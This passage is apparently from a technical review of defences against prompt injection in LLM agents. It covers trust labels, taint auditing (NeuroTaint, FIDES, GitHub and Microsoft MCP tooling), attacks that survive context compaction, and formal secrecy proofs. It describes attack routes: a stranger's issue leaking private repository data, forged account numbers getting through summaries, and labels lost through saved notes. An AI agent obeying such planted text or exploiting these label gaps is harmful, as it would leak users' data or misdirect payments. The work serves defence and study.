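NeuroTaint made 187 correct flags, 16 false alarms and 13 misses, for an F1 of 0.928. A baseline that the designers call FIDES made 108 correct flags, 106 false alarms and 92 misses, for an F1 of 0.522. That is below the 0.667 that a program would have scored by flagging all 400 scenarios.

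The totals hide large differences between kinds of scenario.

| Kind of scenario | Should it be flagged? | Scenarios | NeuroTaint flagged | Baseline flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied or partly copied wording | Yes | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| One fragment of a long source | Yes | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Content reworded over several steps | Yes | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Borderline rewording | Yes | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Redirected decision | Yes | 40 | 37 | 17 |
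| Passed between sessions or agents | Yes | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Source that is trusted or has no label | Yes | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Source and action present, but unconnected | No | 140 | 1 | 94 |
| Several sources on one topic | No | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Content the model could have known anyway | No | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Clean runs | No | 40 | 0 | 0 |

NeuroTaint's main advantage is that it over-taints far less than the baseline. Of the 140 controls in which an untrusted source and a consequential action both occur but are unrelated, it flagged one and the baseline flagged 94.

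NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 controls in which several sources covered the same topic. Its designers describe its false alarms as the limit of its precision rather than a collapse on ordinary cases, but that understates a failure on every control of this kind. The order of the tests probably explains the failure. A source on the right topic resembles the action's arguments, so a text test reports a flow and the program skips the counterfactual test, which can add a flag but can't remove one.

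These controls make up only 7 percent of the scenarios that should not be flagged. If they made up half, and NeuroTaint's error rates stayed the same, its F1 would fall to about 0.77. Agents that handle mail or research often read several documents on one subject, so the benchmark's mix of scenarios probably overstates how well NeuroTaint would do on that kind of work.

In another test, a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed the 203 flagged scenarios. It rejected all 16 false alarms and kept 179 of the 187 correct flags. But it had been instructed to treat topical overlap as a reason to clear a case and the benchmark's test markers as sensitive content, and a reviewer of real logs would have neither hint.

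### Problems with the comparison

The same people built NeuroTaint and the TaintBench benchmark. Several of TaintBench's categories correspond to NeuroTaint's tests, including those for exact markers, shared wording and fragments, and NeuroTaint caught every scenario in these three. The designers fixed the scenarios and their labels before comparing the detectors, which rules out relabelling afterwards, but they could still have written scenarios that suited the tests.

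More worryingly, the designers mention that "safe-control policies" use a stricter similarity threshold of 0.95 instead of 0.60. If this means the policies for the control scenarios, NeuroTaint was harder to trigger in the cases where it should not have raised an alarm, and the 1 false alarm in 140 would be weak evidence of how it performs on logs nobody has sorted beforehand.

The benchmark also labels each scenario by what it was designed to do, regardless of what happened in the run. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, NeuroTaint caught 54.7 percent of the scenarios it was meant to flag, down from 93.5 percent. The designers attribute this to stronger models sometimes refusing before they reach the action. Those runs contain no flow to find but still count as misses, so the score mixes the auditor's errors with the agent's good behaviour.

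On two benchmarks from other researchers, the systems had nearly equal F1 scores, differing by 0.001 on both versions of InjecAgent and tying at 0.760 on a subset of ToolEmu. Those benchmarks label unsafe actions rather than flows, so they are a poor test of NeuroTaint's main claim. Still, all the evidence for a large advantage comes from TaintBench.

### What the FIDES baseline measured

FIDES is a planner and doesn't judge whether one thing influenced another. The NeuroTaint paper uses it as a baseline, which it describes as relying mainly on tool policies and on labels for sources and actions, and as treating a path from a source to an action as strong evidence of a flow. The baseline had the same lists of sources and actions as NeuroTaint, but the paper's account of the experiment doesn't explain how the planner was turned into a detector.

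The conversion seems to have worked unevenly. On four frameworks (Google ADK, AgentScope, browser-use and Skyvern), the baseline flagged none of the 80 scenarios. On each of 12 others, it flagged 8 of the 10 controls. An agent's labels should not depend this much on which library runs the loop, so the baseline may have failed to recognise some frameworks' tool calls.

Its 23 misses among the 40 redirected decisions are even less consistent with labels as Costa and colleagues define them. In their basic planner, any call the agent chooses after reading an untrusted email is untrusted, whether or not it contains the email's words. A label for the whole conversation would therefore have caught all 40, provided the sources were labelled correctly.

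The full version of FIDES shouldn't miss them either, because its planner either never reads the hidden email or taints its context by opening it. The misses seem to come from checking paths between tools instead of the label of the context. (The formal guarantee that Costa and colleagues prove does leave out implicit flows, which may be why the designers expected FIDES to miss them.)

The misses on stored notes depend more on whether a system keeps its labels between runs. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) points out that FIDES discards its labels at the end of each run. A memory store that preserved them would still mark the note as untrusted in the next session.

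A correct label for the whole conversation would not have beaten NeuroTaint, though. If it caught all 200 real flows and raised a false alarm on every control except the 40 clean ones, its F1 would be 0.714. TaintBench therefore supports the claim that reading the log can be far more selective than the join, but it is weak evidence that labels miss redirected decisions.

### The three emails, audited

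NeuroTaint's sample policy treats the whole email-reading tool as an untrusted source, so it would not distinguish colleagues' emails from strangers'. Suppose a deployer has instead set up NeuroTaint to treat only Email 3, the stranger's, as untrusted. The table shows what the audit would probably report for different versions of the task.

| What happened | Text tests | Counterfactual test | Report | Correct? |
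|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sent a summary that covers Email 3 | Match | Not run | Flow from Email 3 | Yes |
| Email 2 asked for a meeting, and Email 3 is about parking | No match | Entry would still exist | Nothing | Yes |
| Email 2 asked for a meeting, and Email 3 discusses the same project | Match | Not run | Flow from Email 3 | No |
| Email 3 asked for a meeting, and the agent made an entry with a generic title | No match | No entry | Flow from Email 3 | Yes |
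| Email 3 claimed all meetings were off, and the agent made no entry | No call to check | Not run | Nothing | No |

The audit gets the parking email right, which the join could not do. It gets the project email wrong because the colleague's request and the stranger's remarks share names and dates, and the calendar entry resembles both. It failed on TaintBench's overlapping sources for the same reason.

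In the last row, the stranger's email stopped the agent from doing something. NeuroTaint starts its checks at consequential calls, so it has nothing to check when an action never happens. A policy check on labels has the same limitation.

### What an audit can replace

An audit cannot replace a policy check on messages and payments, because by the time it traces one to Email 3, the message has gone out and the money may be unrecoverable. Investigators can use the audit to find which stored notes to delete and which other sessions read them. Deployers can also use it to estimate how many of the calls that a label would have blocked had no connection to the untrusted text, which would help them decide where finer labels are worth the effort.

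The reports are less useful when real flows are rare. Half of TaintBench's scenarios contain one. If a company's agents took 10,000 consequential actions and strangers influenced 10 of them, an audit at NeuroTaint's TaintBench rates (catching 93.5 percent of flows and wrongly flagging 1 unconnected action in 140) would report about 9 real flows and 71 false ones. Someone could read 80 reports, but there would be too many to read if many more of the actions involved overlapping sources.

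The audit is fast enough that a developer might want to run it before each action instead of afterward. On average it took 0.25 seconds per unit of execution, and its counterfactual queries used 457 tokens. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), AttriGuard already applies a counterfactual test to proposed tool calls while the agent is running. NeuroTaint's errors would matter more if it were used this way, because its 13 misses in 200 would become 13 actions that ran. Its judge also sees the planted text, since it reads the original history next to the edited one, and none of TaintBench's categories involves an attacker who aims that text at the auditor.

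ExpGuard does its counterfactual reruns in advance. It runs tasks with and without a suspicious piece of stored experience, and uses the differences to train a model that scores the risk before an agent reuses such experience. The agent then waits only for the score. The training cases have to resemble later attacks, a weakness that Sightline's calibration shares.

Logs are also a poor guide to how a policy would have affected an agent's work. An earlier version of *MCPHunt* (2026), a framework for testing how data crosses between an agent's tool servers, replayed a guard over 3,615 stored logs and reported no remaining unsafe writes for four of five models. A correction withdraws that result and relies instead on a live run with one model, in which each blocked write changed what the agent could do next. A replay can count the calls that a guard would have stopped, but it cannot show whether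 the agent would have found another route or given up on the task.

An audit also assumes that nobody has tampered with the log. Ouyang and Hou object that NeuroTaint's stored labels have no cryptographic protection, so anyone who can write to the agent's memory unnoticed can relabel a planted note as trusted. Their system signs each entry together with its label, so a changed label no longer matches its signature. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works in *From Agent Traces to Trust* and found few reports of logs that reveal tampering. They also found no benchmark in their catalogue that tests the whole chain from source to outcome.

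Wang and colleagues also distinguish evidence that supports an action from anything that influenced it. A false note in memory can cause a payment without justifying it. NeuroTaint detects only influence, so its report would look the same for a genuine invoice as for a forged one, and a person would still have to judge whether the payment was right.

Ouyang and Hou's system shows what happens when similar evidence feeds a check that runs before the action. It records which earlier entries influenced each new memory entry and gives each link a weight. If every link in a chain from an outside source is stronger than a threshold, the last entry counts as untrusted and cannot justify a sensitive call. In one of their tests, the weight starts at 0.9 and shrinks by a factor of 0.7 with each rewording, so the fifth link has a weight of

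0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22

With a threshold of 0.3, the system blocks the action after one rewording but lets it run after five, whereas the join does not weaken with rewording. The weights in this example are from a fixed schedule, not a real model, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is. In NeuroTaint's results, 7 of the 13 misses were scenarios in which the agent had reworded the content several times, which suggests the same problem.

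## Trust labels in GitHub's and Microsoft's agent tools

The trust labels that have reached developers' tools take the join of the labels on everything an agent has read, without estimating how much each input influenced the output. The tools set most starting labels by where the data came from. Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub added such labels to three tools in 2026, all of them experimental or off by default.

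Two of the tools rely on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, for instance to read issues in a code repository or post to a chat channel. The client, which is the program that runs the agent, fetches each server's list of tools, sends the calls and receives the results. An agent often uses several servers run by different organisations.

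### What developers can use

| Tool | What it does with labels | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Agent Framework, a library for building agents | Joins labels, checks them before tool calls, and can hide untrusted text | Experimental since May 20, 2026, in Python only |
| GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line | Keeps one label for the conversation and checks calls to some GitHub tools | Experimental, behind a flag named `FIDES_IFC` |
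| GitHub's MCP server | Attaches a label to tool results but enforces nothing itself | Off unless the client's settings request it |

The Agent Framework module is named FIDES after the research system. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), which announced the module, a developer labels the data that each tool returns as trusted or untrusted, and as public, private or user identity (the level for credentials and personal details). Each tool has a setting that blocks it whenever the context is untrusted, and another that sets the highest confidentiality level the context may have. In a dry-run mode, the module tracks labels without blocking anything and logs the calls it would have stopped.

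The module's default for unlabelled tools has changed since the launch. In May, it treated their output as trusted and public. Microsoft's current documentation gives the default as untrusted and public and describes this as failing closed, which is true only of integrity. If a developer forgets to label a tool that reads salary records, the module treats the salaries as public, so a limit on what may go into a public comment does not block them.

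pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026) documents the label package for GitHub's server. In the version dated May 11, "public" was the only confidentiality value, so the package could not mark anything as private. The May 18 version had labels for files, issues and search results. By mid-June, GitHub had added thirteen more kinds of label, including ones for workflow logs and security alerts.

GitHub (2026) announced that MCP would drop sessions on July 28, so a server can no longer rely on a protocol session to remember earlier calls. This does not affect Microsoft's labels, because the client keeps the context's label and sends it with every call.

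On November 17, someone uploaded two unauthorised versions of the Agent Framework's Python package, containing code that steals credentials, to the public index that developers install from. Microsoft (2026) reported on November 25 that both versions were gone from the index, but that the project's code repository was still unavailable, with no date for its return. Label checks don't protect against this kind of attack, because they inspect an agent's tool calls and the malicious code was in the library that performs the checks.

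### How a label travels with a call

MCP messages have a metadata field, `_meta`, where clients and servers can put their own information. Microsoft uses it to label both calls and results. Each label comes with a path to the part of the message it covers. The path `$` means the whole message, and `$.arguments.content` means the argument named "content".

A part without its own label inherits one, either from a container around it or from a part inside it. For example, if a server labels only the body of one email in a list as untrusted, the unlabelled list also becomes untrusted.

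Microsoft's example is a call that posts a message about a product announcement to a channel in Teams, its workplace chat program.

| Part of the call | Integrity | Who may read it | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole request | Untrusted | Everyone | Stated |
| Team and channel | Untrusted | Everyone | Inherited from the request |
| Text of the message | Trusted | Two named people | Stated |

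The whole request carries the label of the agent's context. A mixture like this could arise if the agent had read a public web page and taken the message from a hidden variable without opening it.

When a server lists its tools, it can attach a policy to each one, written in Rego, a language for access rules. The client runs the policy before it sends the call. The policy for posting to Teams works like this:

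1. If the context is trusted, allow the call.
2. Otherwise, fetch the list of the channel's members and remove everyone who may read the text.
3. If nobody is left, allow the call.
4. If somebody is left, ask the user, and list the people who would gain access.

This is the robust declassification that Kolluri and colleagues described. The context in the example is untrusted, so the policy has to check the channel's members. If they are only the two named people, the message is sent without asking the user for approval. If there is a third member, the user sees that person's identifier, which is more useful than a general request to approve a message.

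Most servers have neither labels nor policies. Microsoft therefore released a gateway, a program that runs between a client and an ordinary server and adds both. For every tool, somebody has to describe the format of its results, write a function that computes the labels of the results from the labels of the arguments, and write or choose a policy. CaMeL's designers acknowledged much the same burden.

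### The public issue and the private repository

The best-known test case is a GitHub issue in which a stranger asks an agent to copy private material into a public comment. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison credits the original 2025 attack to Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner. The attack works because the agent can read everything the repositories' owner can.

With labels, Microsoft's version of the task runs as follows.

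| Step | Label of the new data | Context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The owner asks the agent to handle the issue | Trusted, public | Trusted, public |
| The agent reads the issue | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public |
| The agent reads a file in the private repository | Trusted, private | Untrusted, private |
| The agent tries to post a public comment | None | The policy stops the call |

This rule needs both labels. An agent that works only on public repositories can comment freely because its context is public, though untrusted, and one that works only on private repositories can comment there because its context is trusted, though private. However, if the agent has read nothing private, a stranger's issue can still determine what it writes in a public comment, such as a recommendation to install a malicious package.

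The Agent Framework handles the same attack with a cruder rule. Its example sets "public" as the limit for the tool that posts comments, so the module blocks any call to it when the context is private. This would also stop a maintainer from quoting a private file in a public issue, even if the agent had read nothing from strangers. The Teams policy would allow the equivalent message, because its first step accepts any call from a trusted context.

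### Reader lists and confidentiality levels

In the case of Alex, Priya and Marco, intersecting the reader lists of the two emails left only Alex, so the agent could not send Marco the sales figures without asking.

This result depends on labels that contain names. In the Agent Framework, both emails would probably count as private, so their combined label would be private too. A mail tool with "private" as its limit would then send Priya's figures to Marco, while a limit of "public" would block every reply, so no choice of level distinguishes the two recipients.

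GitHub's server also sends only the word "private". According to pkg.go.dev, the client looks up the actual readers through GitHub when data is about to leave. Looking them up this late means the client uses current permissions. But suppose an agent reads one repository open to Alex and Priya and another open to Alex and Marco, then writes a comment in the second. Only Alex may read the comment, but the client can't work that out unless it remembers both repositories, because the combined label is just "private".

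### Labels that follow the source

According to Microsoft, GitHub's server treats files and issues from public repositories as untrusted and those from private repositories as trusted. GitHub describes the rule more carefully in its own documentation, especially for issues.

| Data | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| File or commit in a public repository | Untrusted | Public |
| File or commit in a private repository | Trusted | Private |
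| Issue | Untrusted, even in a private repository | Same as the repository |
| Workflow log | Untrusted | Same as the repository |
| Published release | Trusted | Same as the repository |
| Draft release | Trusted | Private |
| List of collaborators | Trusted | Private, even for a public repository |
| Security alert | Untrusted | Private, even for a public repository |

The rule treats public files as untrusted because anyone can propose changes to them through a pull request, but somebody with write access has to accept those changes. A README file that the maintainers have reviewed therefore gets the same label as a comment that a stranger has just posted. An agent working on an open-source project has an untrusted context as soon as it reads a file. This over-tainting affects the projects that most need labels.

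The same server has a lockdown mode that restricts content from untrusted contributors in public repositories (GitHub, 2025). Labels would be finer if they also depended on the author's standing, so that an issue from a maintainer would be trusted. It would then matter more whether a maintainer had pasted in somebody else's text.

The rule makes the opposite mistake with private repositories. It labels their files trusted because only collaborators can change them, but collaborators copy in other people's code, customers' messages and error logs, any of which may contain planted text. An attacker who takes over a collaborator's account, or persuades a collaborator to commit a file, can also get their text labelled trusted. Releases have a similar weakness, because release notes often repeat the titles that outsiders gave their pull requests.

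A search across several repositories returns one label for the whole result. If 49 of the 50 issues are public and one is private, the result is private, and the agent can no longer post any of them publicly after reading the untrusted text. The reason given in GitHub's documentation is that the items arrive together and the agent could copy any of them anywhere. Separate labels would help only if the client could keep the items apart, as hidden variables do. Microsoft's Agent Framework, by contrast, accepts a label for each item.

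The same documentation labels an empty search result as public because it contains no repository data. That overlooks an implicit flow. If an agent searches a private repository for reports of a particular flaw and finds none, the empty result reveals that nobody has reported it there.

### Who answers for a label from a server

A client that receives a label usually has no way to check it. The protocol's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), discusses the same problem with tool annotations, an older feature that lets a server describe its tools, for instance as read-only or destructive. The specification calls these annotations hints, and clients must not trust them unless they trust the server. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked what use a client could make of an annotation it couldn't rely on. The compromise leaves each client to decide which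 servers to trust, and in practice most clients trust any server the user has chosen to install.

Wrong labels do not all do the same harm. A server that marks its data as more restricted than necessary only makes the agent less useful. A server that marks planted text as trusted disables the check. A client can allow for this by choosing its own label for each server and joining it with the one the server supplies:

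ℓ(result) = ℓ(server's claim) ⊔ ℓ(client's view of the server)

A server the client considers untrusted could then never produce trusted data, whatever it claimed. This is an inference from how the join works and is not in Microsoft's post.

Advertised policies need the same caution. A company that runs a chat service knows who belongs to each channel and has good reason to write a strict policy for posting there. But a malicious server could advertise a policy that allows everything, and it would receive any private text in a call before its tool ran. Only a policy that the client chooses can prevent that.

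Microsoft also suggests deriving rules from the existing annotations. A client could allow read-only tools that don't access external systems, allow those that do only if all their arguments are public, and ask the user about destructive tools. But a tool with no annotations counts as destructive by default, and many servers don't annotate their tools. A client that followed these rules strictly would ask about nearly every call to such a server, and the user would soon stop reading the questions.

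The companies involved have not agreed on a common format. In March 2026, the Model Context Protocol blog listed five open proposals for new annotations, including one on trust and sensitivity that GitHub and OpenAI co-wrote. A working group with members from several large companies planned to consider whether to annotate results as well as tools. The blog's test for proposals is whether an annotation is a hint, which is still useful if some servers get it wrong, or a contract, which has to be true. For guarantees, it recommends using network controls or the software that runs the agent instead of annotations. Trust labels on results don't fit either category well, because the client enforces them strictly but has to trust that they are accurate.

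### Saved text and reloaded conversations

An agent can lose an untrusted label by saving text and reading it back later. For example, it might read a stranger's public issue, save a summary in a private repository, and read that file the next day. GitHub's server bases the label on the repository, so the summary comes back labelled as trusted, although no one decided to trust it. A client can prevent this by refusing to write to private repositories from an untrusted context, as the Agent Framework's example does for files, but then the agent cannot keep notes on anything strangers send.

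The alternative is to store the label with the text, as SPA does with its saved results. The Agent Framework moved in this direction with several changes in version 1.26.0, released on November 13 and listed in Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026). When the module reloads a conversation, it now gives a conservative label to any message stored without one. If a service holds the history and the module can't match it exactly to its own record, the module refuses to continue. Developers can also supply a function that labels messages from context providers, the components that add material such as memories to the context.

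These repairs are sensible, and they indicate how easily content lost its labels in the preceding six months. The module tracked labels within a run, but an agent in regular use also reloads old runs, receives memories from other components and continues conversations stored on another company's server.

### When a summary replaces the conversation

Compaction is another way long sessions lose labels. When a conversation nears the limit of what the model can read, the program running the agent asks a model to summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary.

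Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in two coding agents, 100 in Anthropic's Claude Code and 1,008 in OpenAI's Codex. Every time, the program inserted the summary as a user message. The next model call therefore received a model-written account of the emails, files and web pages the agent had read, formatted as if the user had typed it.

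Their experiments concern request-derived authorisers, which are programs that work out from the user's request what an agent may do and block everything else. They used one called Progent, which has a model write a list of permitted tools and arguments based on the latest user message. After compaction, that message is the summary. Progent normally writes its policy once per session, but Fei and colleagues had it write a new one for each request, which exposes the policy to the summary. They did this because the agent completed only 7 of the 60 second tasks with a single policy, compared with 41 when Progent wrote a new one for each request.

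In one test, the user gives the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The notice, which an attacker wrote, states a different account number as plain information. After the conversation is compacted into a summary, the user asks the agent to pay the rent. When OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the policy from the summary, it permitted payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91 percent). The newer GPT-5.5 permitted it in 59 percent. Neither model permitted it when the policy came from the user's own messages. Fei and colleagues then let an agent act in 80 of these sessions, and it paid the attacker in 33.

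The position of the text mattered more than its wording. In a separate test on banking tasks, a summary inserted as a user message led to a policy that named the attacker's account in 16 of 30 cases, compared with none of 28 when the same summary was inserted as a tool result.

One might hope that a good summariser would flag anything suspicious. When the planted text was an instruction, two recent models did flag it, in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account. When it was an ordinary-looking account number, they mostly did not. Fei and colleagues prove that this is a general limit. Let p_L be the probability that a policy accepts a value from a genuine record, and p_A the probability that it accepts one from a forged record. For any system that sees only the text,

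p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

Here P_L and P_A are the probability distributions of the text in the two cases, and TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If the forger copies the format of genuine records perfectly, the distance is zero, and the system accepts forgeries as often as genuine records. A label avoids this limit only if it records information that isn't in the text, such as who sent it. A genuine notice and a forged one that arrive through the same unauthenticated channel would get the same label.

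### The label a summary needs

Fei and colleagues did not test trust labels, but the same mistake would make the labels fail. Costa and colleagues treat user messages as trusted. A client that labelled messages by position would mark the summary as trusted, and once the original messages were gone, the label of the whole context would change from untrusted to trusted.

In the three-email task, the summary might contain the line "the user wants a calendar entry for Thursday's meeting" when the stranger asked for the meeting. The trusted-action policy would have blocked the entry before compaction, but afterwards it would allow the entry and every other consequential action.

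The model that writes a summary reads all the messages it replaces, so under the least-trusted-input rule the summary takes the join of their labels. The context's label already includes those labels, so replacing the messages with their summary (compaction) doesn't change it. In a session that lasts for days, the first stranger's email determines the integrity label of every later summary. Reader lists shrink in the same way, so an assistant working through Alex's mail soon has a context that only Alex may read.

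Microsoft lists "compaction-aware label decay" among possible changes to the Agent Framework. A label that weakened with each summary would be a form of endorsement, and Fei and colleagues' results suggest that it would be a poor one. In 20 live Claude Code sessions, the automatic summary kept the attacker's account number 19 times, though Claude's own summaries recorded it as an instruction the agent had declined, and the policies left it out. Summaries are meant to keep exact names and numbers, and those are what an attacker most wants to get through. Microsoft also notes that a developer can drop an untrusted issue from the context, but the developer would also need to drop the replies the model wrote after reading it.

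A program could instead write two summaries, one from the trusted messages alone and one from everything else, and keep the second in a hidden variable. Siddiqui and colleagues' second run is based on this idea. But the trusted summary would contain little, because once the agent has read one untrusted email that wasn't hidden, only the user's new messages are trusted.

Fei and colleagues arrive at the same small set of messages by a different method. Their witnessed-request gate attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives. At compaction, a trusted program copies those messages unchanged and signs the complete list in order. The agent receives the summary, but the model that writes the policy receives only the signed messages. If a message is missing, altered or out of place, the policy permits nothing.

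They tested this on 40 AgentDojo sessions with planted instructions, continuing each one after compaction.

| The policy comes from | The agent reads | Attacker's actions completed | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summary | The summary, as a user message | 7 | 9 |
| The new request alone | The summary, as a tool result | 0 | 18 |
| The gate | The summary, as a user message | 0 | 13 |
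| The gate | The summary, as a tool result | 0 | 19 |
| The gate | The user's messages only | 1 | 26 |
| The request, with no compaction | The full conversation | 2 | 27 |

The results in the second row are nearly as good as those in the fourth, so most of the gain in this test came from moving the summary out of the user's position. The gate does better when an earlier message contains something the policy needs. In the rent test, a policy written from the last request alone never restricted the recipient, because the user had given the landlord's account earlier. The single attack in the fifth row also succeeded without compaction, so the gate did not cause it. The test replayed benchmark sessions, and nobody has built the gate into a commercial agent.

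The gate also gives no protection when the user lets a document supply a value. If the user says "make the change the notice asks for", the signed messages contain no account number, so the gate cannot distinguish a forged notice from a real one. A trusted label on the user's message has the same weakness, because the message's meaning depends on text the user did not write.

OpenAI made a simpler change to Codex on October 15, 2026, so that its automatic reviewer now attributes summaries to the assistant instead of the user. Fei and colleagues built their own version of such a filter, and it matched the gate as long as the conversation stayed inside one running program. When they replayed old messages through a file that the agent could write to, the filter accepted them but the gate refused them. Stored labels have the same weakness, which is why Ouyang and Hou sign their memory entries.

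### Other agents and clients that ignore labels

Handing work to another agent can make untrusted text look trusted, as a summary can. Fei and colleagues examined 78 transcripts of sub-agents in Claude Code, which are separate sessions that an agent starts to do part of a task. In each, the parent agent had written the first request, and the sub-agent received it as a user message. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this arrangement let a planted instruction pass between CaMeL agents. A sub-agent that kept trust labels would have to start from the parent's context label instead of "trusted". Microsoft's format has a place for that label in every tool call, so an agent called as a tool by another agent could read it there, provided both sides agree to use it.

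According to Model Context Protocol, off-the-shelf clients ignore metadata keys they don't recognize, including labels. Microsoft presents this as compatibility, since a server can add labels without breaking anything. But GitHub's labels don't protect users whose clients haven't implemented the checks, and the server has no way to detect whether a client has.

When Microsoft described the Copilot CLI flag, the flag covered only selected tools from GitHub's server. An agent might read a planted instruction on a web page through another server and then open a private repository through GitHub's. If the client does not label the web page, the agent's context is labelled trusted and private, as it would be if the agent had worked only on the user's own code, and the rule that blocks the public comment does not apply.

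## Proofs and adversarial tests of what the labels guarantee

Labels protect a client only if it runs the checks. Proofs establish what the checks guarantee for a mathematical model of an agent, and adversarial tests show how well they hold up against particular attackers. So far, even for a client that runs every check, both give weaker assurance than the zero attack rates on AgentDojo suggest.

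### Explicit secrecy and non-interference

Information-flow control usually aims for non-interference, which means that changing the private data does not change what an observer of only the public data sees. Costa and colleagues claim a weaker property, explicit secrecy, for their tracking loop.

Take two starting states of the user's data, d₁ and d₂, that agree on everything public, written d₁ ≈ d₂. Let run(d) be the final state after the agent has worked from d, making whatever choices it makes. Non-interference requires

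run(d₁) ≈ run(d₂)

For explicit secrecy, take the calls the agent actually made when it started from d₁, and let g be their combined effect on the data. The property requires

g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂)

Here the same calls run on both states, even if the agent would have chosen different calls had it started from d₂. This two-line program satisfies explicit secrecy and breaks non-interference:

```
surplus = read_private_accounts() > 0
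if surplus: add_one_to_public_counter()
```

If the accounts show a surplus, the agent adds one to the counter. Once made, the call adds one whatever the accounts contain, so explicit secrecy holds. Non-interference fails, because anyone who can read the counter learns whether there is a surplus. The permitted-flow policy doesn't prevent this leak, because it compares the recipients with the labels on a call's arguments, and this call has no arguments.

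Costa and colleagues settled for explicit secrecy because they judged non-interference too restrictive. Once an agent had used a tool that may read private data, non-interference would essentially forbid it from using any tool that may write public data. They point out that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on smartphones, accept the same compromise. Their model also leaves out timing and the length of network packets.

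The paper's appendix contains the definitions and one supporting lemma, but no proof that the loop satisfies explicit secrecy. The definition of explicit secrecy also assumes that the model always gives the same reply to the same conversation, whereas deployed models usually sample their replies.

Taken literally, the definition is also weaker than its name suggests (an inference from the definitions that the paper does not discuss). It treats the conversation as part of the program, which stays fixed while the data vary. Suppose the agent reads a salary into the conversation and then emails it to an outsider. The text of the email is already fixed, so running the same email call on different data sends the same salary, and the definition does not count this as a leak. The policy check would still block the email, because the salary keeps its label in the conversation.

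The trusted-action policy also goes further than explicit secrecy, because it checks the label on the choice of tool as well as the labels on the contents of the call.

Garby and colleagues describe this result inconsistently. In their introduction they credit FIDES with a non-interference theorem, but in their review of related work they say explicit secrecy, the term Costa and colleagues used.

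### The theorem of the LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues proved a form of non-interference for their own small programming language, the LLMbda calculus, first released in February 2026. It extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language built from functions. A program can prompt a model, start a separate conversation, clear a conversation and run code that the model writes. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation.

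One of the two leaks in CaMeL that motivated the proof occurs when a secret decides whether a program changes a variable. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if the change happens. If the program skips the change, the variable keeps its public label, although its unchanged value also reveals the secret. The calculus instead stops a run that tries to add to a public conversation inside a branch that depends on a secret.

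The other leak is in the loop that lets CaMeL try again after a program fails, which runs outside the code that tracks labels. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit and ten attempts can distinguish 1,024 possible values.

The main theorem covers every program in the calculus and any observer who may see only values with certain labels. Changing the values the observer may not see does not change the probabilities of what the observer sees, except for differences that the program's failure to finish could explain.

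The theorem has to be about probabilities because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose a secret is either A or B, and a program answers yes, answers no, or never finishes.

| Outcome | Probability if the secret is A | Probability if the secret is B | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| No | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Never finishes | 0.2 | 0.1 | Not counted |

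Each visible answer has a probability under each of the two secrets, and the theorem requires the larger of these, summed over the answers, to be at most 1. Here the sum is 0.9, so the theorem allows the difference. If A gave "yes" 90 percent of the time and B gave "no" 90 percent of the time, the sum would be 1.8, and no program in the calculus could behave that way. A program that always finishes must give exactly the same probabilities for both secrets.

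Garby and colleagues also bound the leak. If h_A and h_B are the probabilities of never finishing, the distance Δ between the two sets of answers satisfies

Δ ≤ (h_A + h_B) / 2

The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in the probabilities of the visible answers. In the table the distance is 0.05 and the bound is 0.15.

"Termination-insensitive" means that the theorem doesn't cover what someone can learn by noticing that a program has failed to finish. A program that answers when a secret is true and hangs when it is false satisfies the theorem. A failed label check in the calculus also ends the run without a result, so it can reveal the same bit. The semantics doesn't model time, so the theorem doesn't cover response times either.

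Because the guarantee is probabilistic, it doesn't cover individual runs. Two runs may produce different answers by chance, so one log isn't enough to tell whether a secret affected the outcome. The proof also assumes that each reply depends only on the conversation the program has sent. A provider that carried memory from one conversation to another would break that assumption.

The theorem does not assume that the model behaves well, so it holds even if an attacker completely controls what the model writes. Garby and colleagues checked the proofs in Lean, and their theorems apply to the same interpreter that runs the agent. Only the code that sends the request over the network is unverified.

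A second theorem shows that endorsement, which relabels untrusted data as trusted, can't expose secrets, whatever the attacker writes and however often the program endorses. The theorem doesn't guarantee integrity, so a program that endorses a stranger's account number can still pay the stranger.

The calculus also treats every data source and tool as part of the program. In the AgentDojo tests, the bank was a set of functions written in the calculus, and Garby and colleagues list interaction with real external tools as a limitation. The developer of the tool library still has to label the sources correctly and put a check in front of every sensitive action.

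### Comparing an agent with one that ignores injections

Some useful agents violate non-interference. For example, a calendar assistant that tells people when its user is free has to reveal private data to outsiders to do its job. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) therefore compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same runtime checks, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. An agent is relatively secure if any attacker who can use it to distinguish two values of the user's private data could also have distinguished them using the reference agent.

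In the proof, the agent's model is close to a worst case. The attacker chooses which texts the model treats as instructions and when it obeys them, and an obeyed instruction can use anything in the agent's memory. But the attacker must fix the timing in advance, so the proof doesn't cover a model that decides whether to obey after seeing a secret or a refused call.

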